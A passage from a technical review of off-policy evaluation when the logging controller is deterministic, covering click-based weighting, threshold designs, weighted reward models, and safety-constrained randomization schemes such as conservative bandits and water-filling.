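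For smoothness, they chose values of L that few of the observed pairs violated. At AAAI, L = 30 means that if one of the three scores differs by 0.1, expertise can differ by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5. The typical unobserved pair was only 0.0011 away from an observed one, so their expertise can differ by at most about 0.03 points. With L = 100, which fewer than 1% of observed pairs violated, the limit is still only 0.11 points.

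At the workshop, the Manski bounds showed that raising the weight on text similarity from 0.5 to between 0.75 and 0.9 would have improved average expertise. This was possible only because the log was partly random. Above 0.9, the alternative assignments differed so much from the logged one that the bounds became wide, and several reward models gave conflicting estimates. At AAAI, the Manski bounds were too wide to be informative, but the monotonicity bounds indicated that a weight of 0.25 or less would have reduced expertise. Saveski and colleagues also found that the randomization itself reduced expertise very little at either meeting.

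### Clicks in a ranked list

Even if a controller is deterministic, what people do with its output may not be. A website may always show a user the same list of products, but the user sometimes clicks the first and sometimes the third. Tanaka and colleagues use these clicks to evaluate other rankings. They consider rewards that follow a click, such as a purchase or the time someone spends watching a video, and estimate

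V̂ = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_a [p_target(a|x_i) / p_log(a|x_i)] · C_i(a) · R_i(a)

Here p_target(a|x) is the probability that a user in situation x would click item a under the target policy, averaged over the lists that policy might show. p_log(a|x) is the same probability under the logging policy. C is 1 if the user clicked the item and 0 otherwise, and R is the reward after the click. The weights are ratios of click probabilities rather than action probabilities, so they can be finite even if the logging policy always showed the same list.

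Their toy example has three items, which the logging policy always shows in the order A, B, C. The target policy shows this order only a tenth of the time. Ordinary IPW would give every row a weight of 0.1, and in effect count the rewards from the other five orders as zero. The click probabilities lead to much more useful weights:

| Item | Click probability, logging policy | Click probability, target policy | Weight |
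|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.4 |

If a user clicks item C and spends $10, the purchase counts as $24, because the target policy often ranks C higher and would get 2.4 times as many clicks on it. The estimate is unbiased for much the same reason that IPW is, except that the logging policy's click probability is what cancels.

This requires two conditions. Any item that users might click under the target policy must have some chance of a click under the logging policy, which rules out items that the logging policy never shows. The expected reward after a click must also depend only on the user and the item, not on the rest of the list. The second condition would fail if people who click on an expensive kettle are less likely to buy it when a cheaper one is beside it.

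Engineers also have to estimate the click probabilities, which is the weakest part of the method. To calculate p_target, they need a model that predicts how often a user would click on items in lists the controller never showed that user, so the method replaces a model of rewards with a model of clicks. The errors cancel if the model overestimates both probabilities by 20%, but not if it misjudges how much a higher position helps item C. A weight of 3 instead of 2.4, for example, would overstate C's contribution by a quarter. When the reward is the click itself, R is always 1 and the estimate depends entirely on the model of clicks.

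In simulations with a fully deterministic logging policy, the method had lower error than three weighting estimators designed for rankings, at every log size from 500 to 4,000 rows. It did almost as well with click probabilities estimated by a neural network as with the true ones. It was also the most accurate when the other items in the list affected rewards after a click. But every list in these simulations showed all six available items, so the first condition held automatically. The weighting estimators all depend on random rankings, so they were bound to fail, and the main comparisons don't include the direct method, which is the more natural alternative.

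Tanaka and colleagues also used KuaiRec, a data set of viewing records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, with simulated clicks. Both policies were deterministic and filled six places from ten items. The click-based estimates were still the most accurate, but they were noticeably biased because some items in the target policy's list never appeared in the logging policy's list.

### Cases on either side of a threshold

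Many deterministic controllers calculate a score and act if it exceeds a cutoff. Cases just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike but get different actions, almost as if the controller had chosen the action at random. Social scientists call a comparison of such cases a *regression discontinuity design*. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to controllers with many features and several actions, where the boundary between two actions may have a complicated shape.

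Their method requires a copy of the logging policy that engineers can run. For each logged situation, they generate random points close to it, run the policy on all of them, and record how often it takes each action. Far from a boundary, the policy takes the same action at every point. Near one, it might take action 1 at 60 of 100 points and action 2 at the other 40. Narita and colleagues call these shares *approximate propensity scores*. They keep only the rows near a boundary and fit a regression to estimate how much more one action earns than the other, adjusting for the share. The target's value is then

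V(target) = V(log) + Σ_a β_a · average of [π_target(a|x) − π_log(a|x)]

where β_a is the estimated advantage of action a over a baseline action. If a coupon brings in an extra $2 per customer, for example, offering it to 90% of customers instead of 80% adds $0.20 on average.

The comparison near the boundary assumes that expected rewards don't jump there for any reason other than the change in action. Evaluating a policy that changes decisions far from the boundary also requires assuming that the advantage of one action over another is the same in every situation. This second assumption is strange for a controller that treats situations differently, because it implies that a single action is best in all of them. Without that assumption, the estimate still applies to cases at the boundary, and so to a policy that moves the boundary slightly.

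Narita and colleagues ran two simulations, both with a constant advantage, as the method requires. In the first, a controller was deterministic except for a random 1% of its 50,000 decisions. The 500 random rows alone gave a root-mean-square error of about 0.118, and adding the rows near the boundaries reduced it to about 0.112. This small improvement suggests that even a little real randomization can replace much of what the method provides. In the second, a deterministic bandit algorithm made all the decisions. The method's error was about 0.055, compared with 0.342 for a direct method whose linear model didn't fit the rewards.

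They then applied the method to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace in Japan and the US. The company considered customers who had signed up four days earlier and hadn't bought anything yet. A model predicted how much a coupon worth about $8 would increase each customer's purchases, and the controller recommended coupons for the 80% with the highest predictions. Customers with a recommendation went on to spend less than those without one, by 17% of average spending. The model tended to choose people who were unlikely to buy much anyway, so this difference doesn't show that coupons reduced spending. Among customers near the cutoff, the estimated effect was an increase of 35% to 92% of average spending, depending on how close to the cutoff a customer had to be.

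Mercari keeps 10% of each sale, so more coupons are profitable if each extra dollar of discount leads to more than $10 of purchases. The estimates ranged from $80 to $134, and Narita and colleagues conclude that the company should offer more coupons. The evidence is weaker than this range implies. The comparison limited to customers closest to the cutoff used only 2,758 of about 89,500 customers and had a standard error of $130. Widening it to 9,602 customers gave $92 with a standard error of $28, but included people less similar to those at the cutoff. The results also support lowering the cutoff only slightly, unless coupons work equally well on everyone. Deliberately randomizing coupons near the cutoff would reduce the trade-off between precision and similarity.

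### Policies that changed over time

A company may have run several deterministic policies in turn. Langford, Strehl and Wortman prove that evaluation can work even with a deterministic logging policy, as long as it takes every action often enough and its choices don't depend on the situation. For example, a website that cycles through its ads in a fixed order makes no random choices, but it shows each ad to a fair sample of visitors. Langford and colleagues acknowledge that choices in commercial systems typically do depend on the situation, so they apply the result to the choice among past policies instead.

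Strehl and colleagues treat changes in the controller over time as if they were random. In effect, they estimate the propensity of an action in a given situation as the share of the logging period during which the controller would have taken it. If a controller waited on three-year-old machines for four weeks and rebooted them immediately for the next eight, waiting on those machines has a propensity of 1/3, so each wait counts three times.

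If the four weeks were in December, when traffic was heavy, the estimate mixes the effect of waiting with the effect of the season. Engineers can partly check for this by comparing rewards before and during those weeks in situations where both versions of the controller took the same action. If rewards changed there too, something other than the controller version caused that change. If they didn't, a seasonal effect is less likely, but the season might still have affected the machines on which the versions disagreed.

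People's circumstances also change over time, and *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses these changes when there is no overlap in current circumstances. Suppose a clinic never prescribes a drug to patients whose blood pressure is above a limit today. Patients who had the same reading last month may now be on either side of the limit, so given last month's reading, the drug has a propensity between 0 and 1. The method uses these propensities in a doubly robust estimator, which is unbiased if the reward model's error is the same for everyone with the same earlier reading and the same treatment, whatever their reading is today. The log can't be used to check this condition for patients above the limit, because none of them took the drug.

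### Training a reward model for the candidates

Malmir and colleagues at Meta use a reward model trained with extra weight on the logged ads that the candidates would favour. To set the weights, they run every candidate on the logged situations, without showing anything to users, and record which ad it picks. They then train a classifier to predict, from the features of a user and an ad, which policy chose the ad. Suppose each policy supplied the same share of the classifier's training data, and for some combination of user and ad the classifier gives a probability of 0.1 to the production policy and 0.3 to a candidate. Such combinations are then about three times as common under the candidate as under the production policy. Each logged row's weight in training the reward model is the average of these ratios over all the candidates, up to a cap. They use the trained reward model to evaluate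 each candidate by the direct method.

If every policy is deterministic, the logging and candidate policies have no strict overlap where they choose different ads. The ratios are useful only because the classifier treats users and ads with similar features as comparable. The method therefore assumes that similar cases have similar rewards, much as the smoothness bounds do, but with no stated limit on how quickly rewards can change.

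Malmir and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of each candidate's estimated value is at most the sum of three terms:

- The reward model's average error on ads with reasonable support in the log, meaning that the classifier gives the production policy a probability of at least some threshold τ.
- The share of the candidate's ads that fall below τ, multiplied by the largest possible reward. They call this share the *cold-start mass*.
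- The chance error from evaluating the candidate on a limited number of situations. With five candidates and 20,000 situations, this is about 0.012 at 95% confidence.

Lowering τ reduces the cold-start mass but allows a larger error on the ads that count as supported. With enough data and a good enough model, the only remaining error comes from the cold-start mass. The loss from choosing the wrong candidate is at most twice the largest cold-start mass of any candidate, multiplied by the largest possible reward. If this is more than the company is willing to lose, the rule is to send the candidates to an A/B test.

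This rule is very cautious. A company willing to lose 0.01 in click probability could trust the offline choice only if the cold-start mass was below 0.5% for every candidate. In the simulations, the cold-start mass averaged about 12% even in the trials with the most overlap, where the candidates chosen offline were on average almost exactly as good as the best ones. The rule is so strict because, like the Manski bounds, it allows for a reward model that is as wrong as possible on every poorly supported ad. It would be less strict if the company knew that no ad had a click rate above, say, 10%.

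The weighting helped most in the simulations with little overlap, where the weighted model picked the best candidate 81% of the time and an unweighted one did so 67% of the time. With a lot of overlap, the figures were 98% and 96%. Adding a doubly robust correction, which used the classifier's ratios in place of importance weights, raised the low-overlap figure to 90%.

Meta also tested the method on real advertising traffic, where five candidates had each served some users, so their true click rates were known. Over 50 random samples of the data, the unweighted model picked the best candidate 36% of the time, the weighted model 40%, and the weighted model with the doubly robust correction 44%. Random guessing would pick it 20% of the time. The average error in the estimated values fell from 14.1% to 11.6% with weighting, and to about 2% with the doubly robust correction.

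This was a hard test because the candidates were so similar. The policy that the weighted model ranked first beat the runner-up by an estimated 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 samples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that these candidates should go to an A/B test. A reward model with an 11.6% error can still help choose between policies if it makes similar errors on all of them, but it can't show which is better when the difference is this small.

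### Simulation

A simulation calculates the parts of a system that engineers understand and uses a model for the rest. Malmir and colleagues review several systems that replay past ad auctions. Engineers at Bing, for example, reran logged auctions under new rules to find which ads would have appeared, and used a click model to predict which ads users would have clicked. The auction needs no randomization because its rules determine the result.

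Sometimes the known part is all that matters, as with Azure's shorter waits. But the simulation usually depends on a model of how people or machines respond, and that model has the same gaps as any other reward model. Replaying an auction misses how advertisers change their bids once the rules change, and a simulated robot needs realistic friction and contact. According to Malmir and colleagues, simulation is powerful when the auction and the later stages of the system are fully specified and stable, but they often aren't in large ad systems.

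### What the log can check

Each of these approaches replaces randomization with an assumption, and the log can test some of the assumptions better than others.

| Approach | What it assumes | What the log can check |
|---|---|---|
| Manski bounds | Rewards stay within a known range | No test needed for rewards such as clicks, which are always 0 or 1 |
| Smoothness or monotonicity bounds | Similar situations have similar rewards, or higher scores never mean lower rewards | Whether this is true where the controller tried the action |
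| Click-based weights | The rest of the list doesn't affect the reward after a click, and the click model is right about new lists | Some of it, if similar users saw the same items in different lists |
| Cases near a threshold | Nothing else changes at the cutoff, and for larger policy changes, an action's advantage is the same everywhere | Whether other recorded features jump at the cutoff, and whether the advantage varies along the boundary |
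| Several past policies | The periods were alike apart from the policy | Whether rewards were stable where the policies took the same action |
| Weighted reward model | The model is accurate on the candidates' actions | Its accuracy on logged actions that were left out of training |
| Simulation | The rules are complete and the model of responses is right | Whether replaying the production policy reproduces the log |

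A reward model can predict held-out rows almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a candidate policy, because the production policy chose the actions in those rows too. A simulator that reproduces last month's log may have an error that matters only under the new rules. Manski bounds avoid this problem, but with a deterministic log they can't rank two policies. The other approaches can, if engineers accept an assumption that they can only partly check against the log.

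## What randomization costs now and how to limit it

Engineers who don't want to rely on such assumptions have to randomize, which will make some decisions worse. They usually set a *safety constraint*, a limit on how much worse the logging policy may do than the production policy. "Safe" can refer to several quite different limits, and one that suits a company worried about revenue may be useless to a hospital worried about overdoses.

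### A limit on average reward

The most common constraint is that the logging policy must earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of what the production policy earns:

V(π_log) ≥ (1 − ε) · V(π_prod)

With ε = 0.02 and a production policy that succeeds 70% of the time, the logging policy has to succeed at least 68.6% of the time. The difficulty is that its value depends on the rewards of actions nobody has tried yet. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, and Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, therefore look for logging policies that meet the limit whatever the rewards are, as long as they lie between 0 and 1. Both papers show that this is equivalent to a simple condition on the probabilities. In every situation x, and for every action a,

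π_log(a|x) ≥ (1 − ε) · π_prod(a|x)

This condition guarantees the limit. If we multiply both sides by the action's expected reward, which can't be negative, then sum over actions and average over situations, the left side becomes the value of the logging policy and the right side becomes (1 − ε) times the value of the production policy.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose that in some situation the logging policy takes an action less than 1 − ε times as often as the production policy does. Since the rewards are unknown, that action could earn 1 in that situation and everything else could earn 0. Each policy's value would then be how often it takes that action there, so the logging policy's value would be less than 1 − ε times the production policy's, which breaks the limit.

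If the production policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ε is 0.1, the logging policy must give them at least 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The remaining 0.1 can go anywhere, and the next section covers where to put it. If the production policy is deterministic, the action it chooses keeps a probability of at least 1 − ε, and the alternatives share at most ε.

This rule is very cautious because it allows for the possibility that the alternative never succeeds. In the earlier example, the default succeeds 70% of the time and the alternative 60%, so taking the alternative with probability 0.02 lowers the success rate by 0.002. That is a loss of about 0.3% of the default's 0.7, well below the 2% limit.

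Zhu and Kveton also mention a limit on the absolute loss. Such a limit can be dangerous when rewards are rare. If 1% of visitors click, a limit of 0.01 would permit losing every click.

### Using past data to randomize more

The worst case in the proof is often implausible, and past data can rule it out. Suppose the engineers have already logged 10,000 decisions with the alternative at probability 0.02. The estimate for the alternative is about 0.6 with a standard error of 0.035, so a plausible lower limit is 0.53. The default has thousands of rows, and its plausible upper limit is 0.71. Zhu and Kveton point out that the worst case now gives the lowest plausible reward to actions that gain probability and the highest to those that lose it. With one default and one alternative, the highest probability p that the alternative can have is

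p = ε · U / (U − L)

where U is the upper limit for the default and L the lower limit for the alternative. This is 0.02 × 0.71/0.18, or about 0.08, four times as much as before. The guarantee is only as good as the limits, however. Wan and colleagues' version holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, instead of with certainty.

If the engineers have only a deterministic log, L is 0 and the formula gives p = ε again, however precisely they know the default's reward. But the log can still help them decide how much to randomize in each situation. Suppose half of a website's visitors are subscribers, who accept 90% of its default recommendations, and the other half are newcomers, who accept 10%. Instead of randomizing 2% of the time for both groups, as it could without knowing these rates, the site could randomize 1% of the time for subscribers and 11% for newcomers. If every alternative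 failed, subscribers would lose 1% of their successes and newcomers 11%, but the total would still fall by only 2%.

### The same limit in every situation

Engineers can prevent this kind of shifting by applying the limit separately in each situation, so that newcomers can't lose more than 2% either. This makes a difference only when they use past data, because when nothing is known about rewards, the worst-case condition already applies in every situation.

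Some papers go further and apply the limit to each action the controller takes. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), every chosen action must have an expected reward of at least 1 − ε times that of the default. This restricts which actions the controller can take, but not how often it takes them. If the default has an expected reward of 0.7 and ε is 0.1, the minimum is 0.63, so the controller can never take an alternative with an expected reward of 0.6. If ε is 0.15, the minimum is 0.595, and the controller can take that alternative every time.

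This limits each person's expected loss, but it requires knowing which actions qualify. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) allows only actions that meet the limit under every reward model still consistent with the data. More data rule out more pessimistic models, so the set of allowed actions tends to grow. Early on, the algorithm takes the default action plus a random change too small to break the limit. That makes sense for a temperature setting, but not for a choice between rebooting a machine and waiting, because neither action can be changed slightly toward the other.

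### A budget that builds up over time

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can't afford to be more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any moment. They track a budget:

budget = total reward so far − (1 − ε) × what the default would have earned so far

The budget must never fall below zero. With ε = 0.1 and a default that earns 0.7, each default decision adds 0.07 to the budget. Trying an alternative that earns nothing subtracts 0.63, so the controller needs nine default decisions for each try. If the alternative is already known to earn at least 0.6, a try subtracts at most 0.03, and one default decision adds enough for two tries.

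Their algorithm builds on UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible reward. Before taking that action, their algorithm computes the lowest plausible budget afterwards, and if this is negative, it takes the default instead. A simpler method is to take only the default until the budget covers the most that UCB is likely to lose. Wu and colleagues compare the two by *regret*, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. The simpler method multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly 1/(ε × the default's reward), or about 14 in this example. Their own method adds an amount that grows only slowly with time, and they prove that some such addition is unavoidable.

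The constraint can still increase regret substantially. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) simulates a controller that shows users two items at a time and learns which they prefer. In one setting, the unconstrained version was below the limit for only about the first 190 of 10,000 rounds. The constrained version never fell below the limit but had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained one. Always showing the baseline item led to 2.47 times the regret of the constrained version.

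Wu and colleagues mainly count expected rewards, which leaves out random variation. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the controller actually receives, which better matches the needs of a company that has bills to pay.

A budget limits the running total of losses but does little to protect the people affected on a particular day. After 90,000 default decisions, the budget in this example would allow the company 10,000 failures in a row. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) criticizes constraints of this form because the loss they permit keeps growing in proportion to time. It also cites a result that a learner that sees only the outcomes of its own actions can't keep its total loss, measured against a fixed default, under a fixed cap and still be sure of finding better actions.

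Conservative UCB also makes off-policy evaluation difficult because its choice is deterministic given its past data, so every propensity is 0 or 1. To get a usable log, engineers could keep the budget test and take the alternative with a recorded probability whenever the budget allows. The log would still lack overlap for decisions made when the budget rules out the alternative.

### Harm that is rare and severe

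Limits on average reward are weak where harm is rare and severe. If rewards range from 0 to 1, destroying a customer's data counts the same as showing an ad that nobody clicks, since both score 0. Suppose a controller makes a million decisions and randomizes 1% of them, and each randomized action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a customer's data. The expected number of losses is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. A single loss that reduces a decision's reward from 1 to 0 lowers the average over all decisions by one millionth. Even if all 10,000 randomized decisions destroyed data, total reward would fall by only about 1%, which a 2% limit would allow.

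Engineers can give the harm a larger penalty. If they count each harm as 10,000 lost successes, the expected loss in this example is 10,000 successes, or 1.4% of the 700,000 that the default would produce. But if they don't know the harm rate, they can't calculate this loss and have to allow for harm on every try. The 2% limit then permits only about one try per million decisions.

Another option is to limit the probability of a bad outcome directly. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study doses that increase both the average cost, such as toxicity, and its variability. They require the cost to stay below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ for each decision. This is guaranteed if

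g · (c + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where c is the expected cost at full dose, κ bounds the size of the random variation, and g is the strength of the dose as a share of the full effect. Suppose c is 0.5, κ is 0.2 and τ is 0.6. A limit on expected cost would allow the full dose. If the cost may exceed τ only once in a thousand decisions, g can't be more than about 0.48. In their simulations, a method that limited only the expected cost went over the threshold in 13% to 24% of decisions, compared with 0.02% for theirs.

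This works when the variation has a known bound that isn't too large. If the cost of a dose is occasionally a thousand times higher than usual, κ has to be large enough to cover that, and the permitted dose shrinks to almost nothing. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar concern for controllers whose decisions affect one another by limiting the cumulative cost at every step of every run.

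### What a harmless log can prove

Even if none of the 10,000 randomized decisions does harm, the engineers can't conclude that the actions are safe. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain a relevant rule of thumb, the *rule of three*, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If the chance of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate of harm compatible with the data at 95% confidence is the p that makes this expression equal 0.05, which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

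For 10,000 trials, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000. A controller that then used these actions for its next million decisions might cause 300 serious harms. At the true rate of 1 in 10,000, it would cause about 100, even though there was a 37% chance that the log would contain none. To lower the limit to one in a million, the engineers would need three million harmless trials.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of these injuries ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that regulators require the rule for side effects that didn't appear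 in trials, and that it also applies to subgroups. If 500 of the 10,000 randomized decisions involved elderly patients, the upper limit for them is 6 in 1,000.

Randomization at these levels is therefore a good way to estimate average rewards, but it provides little evidence that an action is free of rare harms. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as laboratory tests or knowledge of how the system works.

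### Actions that are never taken

For known dangers, the simplest constraint is a list of actions that the logging policy never takes. The list can depend on the situation. For example, it may include a drug only for patients who are allergic to it. If the list is right, randomization can't cause those harms.

If engineers forbid the controller from taking certain actions, the log alone can't be used to evaluate policies that take them. For those actions, engineers have to rely on Manski bounds or untested assumptions, as they would with a deterministic log. This doesn't matter if every future policy will forbid the same actions, but if someone forbade an action out of caution, the log will never contain the evidence that could justify allowing it. Engineers would have to test that action separately, perhaps in a simulation first and then on a few closely supervised cases.

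A ban can also conflict with a limit on average reward. If the production policy sometimes takes an action, banning that action violates the worst-case condition, because it might be the only one that yields any reward. To justify the ban, the engineers need evidence that the action's reward is low enough for the other actions to make up for its loss.

### Those who pay and those who benefit

Refusing all randomization can also lose successes, because engineers still replace their policies and choose the replacements on weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues describe a "chicken-and-egg problem", in which a controller can't explore because it might lose too much, but has to explore to do well later. In the earlier example, randomizing with probability 0.1 over 10,000 decisions loses 100 successes. Suppose that without the log, a flawed reward model would sometimes lead the engineers to switch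 to the alternative, and that they would notice only after 100,000 decisions. Each mistake would lose 10,000 successes, so randomizing breaks even if one such log in a hundred prevents a mistake. An A/B test would probably catch the mistake sooner, which makes the benefit smaller, and there is no benefit if nobody uses the log.

This is a strong argument for a website whose regular visitors lose a little now and get better recommendations next month. It is weaker when the losses and the benefits go to different people. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) show in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* that the regret of someone who learns alone keeps growing, though slowly, while someone who can watch that person's choices and results can keep their own regret below a fixed amount forever. People who start using a controller after the logging period are in much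 the same position as the watcher.

Minimizing the total loss can make its division between groups more unequal. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) considers two groups of patients who could both receive an uncertain treatment. Suppose its average reward turns out to be 0.5, while the usual treatment averages 0.6 for group A and 0.8 for group B. Each trial loses 0.1 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so the plan that minimizes total loss runs every trial on group A, and group B gets the information without bearing any of the loss. The paper proves that, under broad conditions, every policy with the lowest possible long-run regret has this kind of unfairness, and that the burden tends to fall on the most disadvantaged groups. The website that randomized 11% of the time for newcomers had the same problem, because newcomers had fewer successes to lose.

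The proposed remedy is to measure how much regret each group saves compared with learning alone, and to choose the policy that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these savings. If any group saved nothing, the sum would be minus infinity, so the chosen policy must benefit every group. In a case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, this spread the benefits more evenly across race and age groups and increased total regret only slightly.

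*Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how exploration burdens particular groups of patients. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, consider the question urgent because automated experiments are spreading to transport and healthcare, where people may have little choice about taking part. Medicine relies partly on consent, which most website visitors never meaningfully give. A separate loss limit for each group prevents the worst imbalances between groups, but it doesn't help a patient who gets the worse treatment this year and won't need treatment again.

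## Designs that learn the most for a given loss

A limit on losses determines how far the logging policy can depart from the production policy, but engineers still have to choose which actions get the extra probability. A good choice can greatly reduce the number of decisions they have to log under the same guarantee. The best choice depends on what they know in advance about the rewards and the policies they will want to evaluate.

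### Mixing in uniform random choice

A company that can accept a 5% loss would usually follow its production policy for 95% of its traffic and pick actions uniformly at random for the rest. This is safe, but Zhu and Kveton show that it often makes poor use of the permitted loss.

In their example, the production policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss limit is 20%. If nobody knows the rewards, every action has to keep at least 80% of its production probability, so the minimums are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48. Mixing in 20% uniform choice gives 0.147, 0.307 and 0.547. All three are well above their minimums because uniform choice often picks actions that the production policy also favours. The engineers can raise the uniform share to 45%, which gives 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48 and puts the third action at its minimum.

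### Raising the rarest actions first

If engineers don't know which policy they will evaluate later, a reasonable aim is to make the smallest probability as large as possible, since the future target may depend on the action that the log covers worst. Zhu and Kveton's method for this is called *water-filling*, because the spare probability goes to the lowest places first, like water poured into an uneven basin. In the example it works as follows:

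1. Set each action to its minimum, which gives 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48 and leaves 0.2 to distribute.
2. Raise the lowest action until it equals the next one. This takes 0.16 and gives 0.24, 0.24 and 0.48.
3. Raise those two together until the remaining 0.04 runs out. The result is 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48.

No policy within the limit can give every action a probability above 0.26. If the first two actions each had more than 0.26, the third would have less than 0.48, which would break the limit.

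For a target that always takes the first action, the main term of IPW's variance is proportional to one divided by that action's probability. Water-filling makes this term 21% smaller than under the 45% uniform mix and 44% smaller than under the 20% mix. For a target that always takes the second action, the term is 21% larger than under the 45% mix. Water-filling may also lose more than the 45% mix in practice, because the guarantee covers only the worst case. If the three actions succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the production policy succeeds 65% of the time, the 45% mix 62.8% and water-filling 62.2%, while the limit would allow a rate as low as 52%.

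Water-filling has no advantage for a deterministic controller. Zhu and Kveton prove that uniform mixing, taken as far as the limit allows, is optimal by this measure if the production probabilities take no more than two values, and a deterministic controller's probabilities are all 0 or 1. With five actions and a 10% limit, the default keeps a probability of 0.9 and each alternative gets 0.025. This requires a uniform share of 12.5% rather than 10%, since a fifth of it goes to the default. Uniform mixing is also optimal when the limit is loose enough to permit uniform choice all the time, which in the three-action example requires a limit of about 44%.

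Past data can help even a deterministic controller. If the engineers know a range for each action's reward, finding the largest possible minimum probability is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Zhu and Kveton also treat rewards known jointly to within a certain distance. In one example, the production policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the loss limit is 10%, and the rewards are known to be close to 1 and 2. Mixing in 10% uniform choice takes the first action with probability 0.23. Using the whole limit without the past data raises this to 0.28, and using the past data can raise it to 0.33. If the rewards are close to 2 and 1 instead, the production policy mostly takes the worse action, so the engineers can safely choose between the two uniformly at random every time.

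In larger simulations with 100 actions, Zhu and Kveton's designs gave more accurate results than mixing in uniformly random actions. They also stayed within the loss limit, which an unconstrained design often exceeded. However, the mixed policy didn't use the past data or all of the allowed loss, so the simulations don't show how much of the improvement came from better placement of the randomization.

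### Comparing one candidate with the production policy

When engineers already have a candidate policy, covering every action equally well is wasteful. Wan and colleagues instead design the logging policy to estimate how much better or worse the candidate is than the production policy, since that difference usually determines whether to deploy it.

Let Δ(a) be the target's probability for action a minus the production policy's. In a single situation with rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimated difference is at most

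(1/N) · Σ_a Δ(a)² / π_log(a)

An action that both policies take equally often has a Δ of zero, so trying it doesn't help compare them. Without a loss limit, the best design is to take each action with probability proportional to the size of its Δ.

With a loss limit, each action starts at its minimum probability. Adding a little probability to action a reduces the sum by Δ(a)²/π_log(a)² times the amount added, so each small portion of the spare probability should go to the action that currently has the largest |Δ(a)|/π_log(a). Water-filling follows the same rule with all |Δ(a)| equal.

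In Wan and colleagues' example, the production policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the target policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Under a 10% loss limit, the minimum probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.45, which leaves 0.1 to distribute. The ratios are 0.83, 3.3 and 0, so the second action gets all of it. The last column of the table gives the sum in the formula, and dividing it by N gives the bound on the variance.

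| Design | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Variance bound × N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in 10% uniform choice | 0.393 | 0.123 | 0.483 | 0.96 |
| Mix in 10% of the target policy | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Mix in as much uniform choice as the limit allows (30%) | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Best design within the limit | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Half production, half target (breaks the limit) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
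| Best design with no limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.36 |

Mixing in 10% uniform choice would require about a third more decisions than the best safe design to reach the same bound. That design needs fewer mainly because it uses the whole limit. Water-filling would produce the same design here, because the action the production policy takes least happens to be one on which the two policies differ.

The comparison design's advantage over water-filling can be much larger when a deterministic controller has many alternatives. Suppose the controller has a default and ten alternatives, the loss limit is 10%, and the target always takes the same alternative. Water-filling gives each alternative a probability of 0.01, and the bound times N is about 101. The comparison design gives the whole 0.1 to the target's action, which reduces this product to about 11. It therefore needs about a ninth as many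 decisions for the same accuracy, but the log has no data on the other nine alternatives.

When there are several situations and the rewards are unknown, the engineers can solve the problem separately for each situation. No single design has the lowest variance for all possible rewards. Wan and colleagues prove that their design has the lowest worst-case variance among policies that meet the limit.

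If there is past data, the design has to meet the limit for every set of rewards that the data leave plausible, and there are infinitely many of these. The algorithm first finds the best design while ignoring the limit. It then finds the plausible rewards under which that design breaks the limit by the most, adds the limit for those rewards as a constraint, and solves again. It repeats these steps until it finds no plausible rewards under which the design breaks the limit.

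Wan and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations with ten actions, 500 new decisions and 100 earlier ones. The rewards were very noisy, with averages between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Wan and colleagues' design almost never exceeded the permitted loss. It also had lower error and detected real improvements more often than mixing in the target policy or using Zhu and Kveton's design. When the permitted loss was very small, uniform choice and an even split between the two policies were slightly more accurate, but they often exceeded it. With no limit on loss, Wan and colleagues' design was more accurate than both.

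The results were similar with images of handwritten digits, where the actions were the ten possible digits and only the correct one earned a reward. The two policies were a decision tree and a logistic regression, each trained on 1,000 images. In further tests where the rewards depended on features that the actions shared, the loss limit reduced accuracy very little, because trying one action also provided information about others.

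### Using estimates of the rewards

The designs so far use rewards only to check the loss limit. Engineers often have a model that predicts each action's chance of success, and Douglas and colleagues use such predictions to decide which actions to log.

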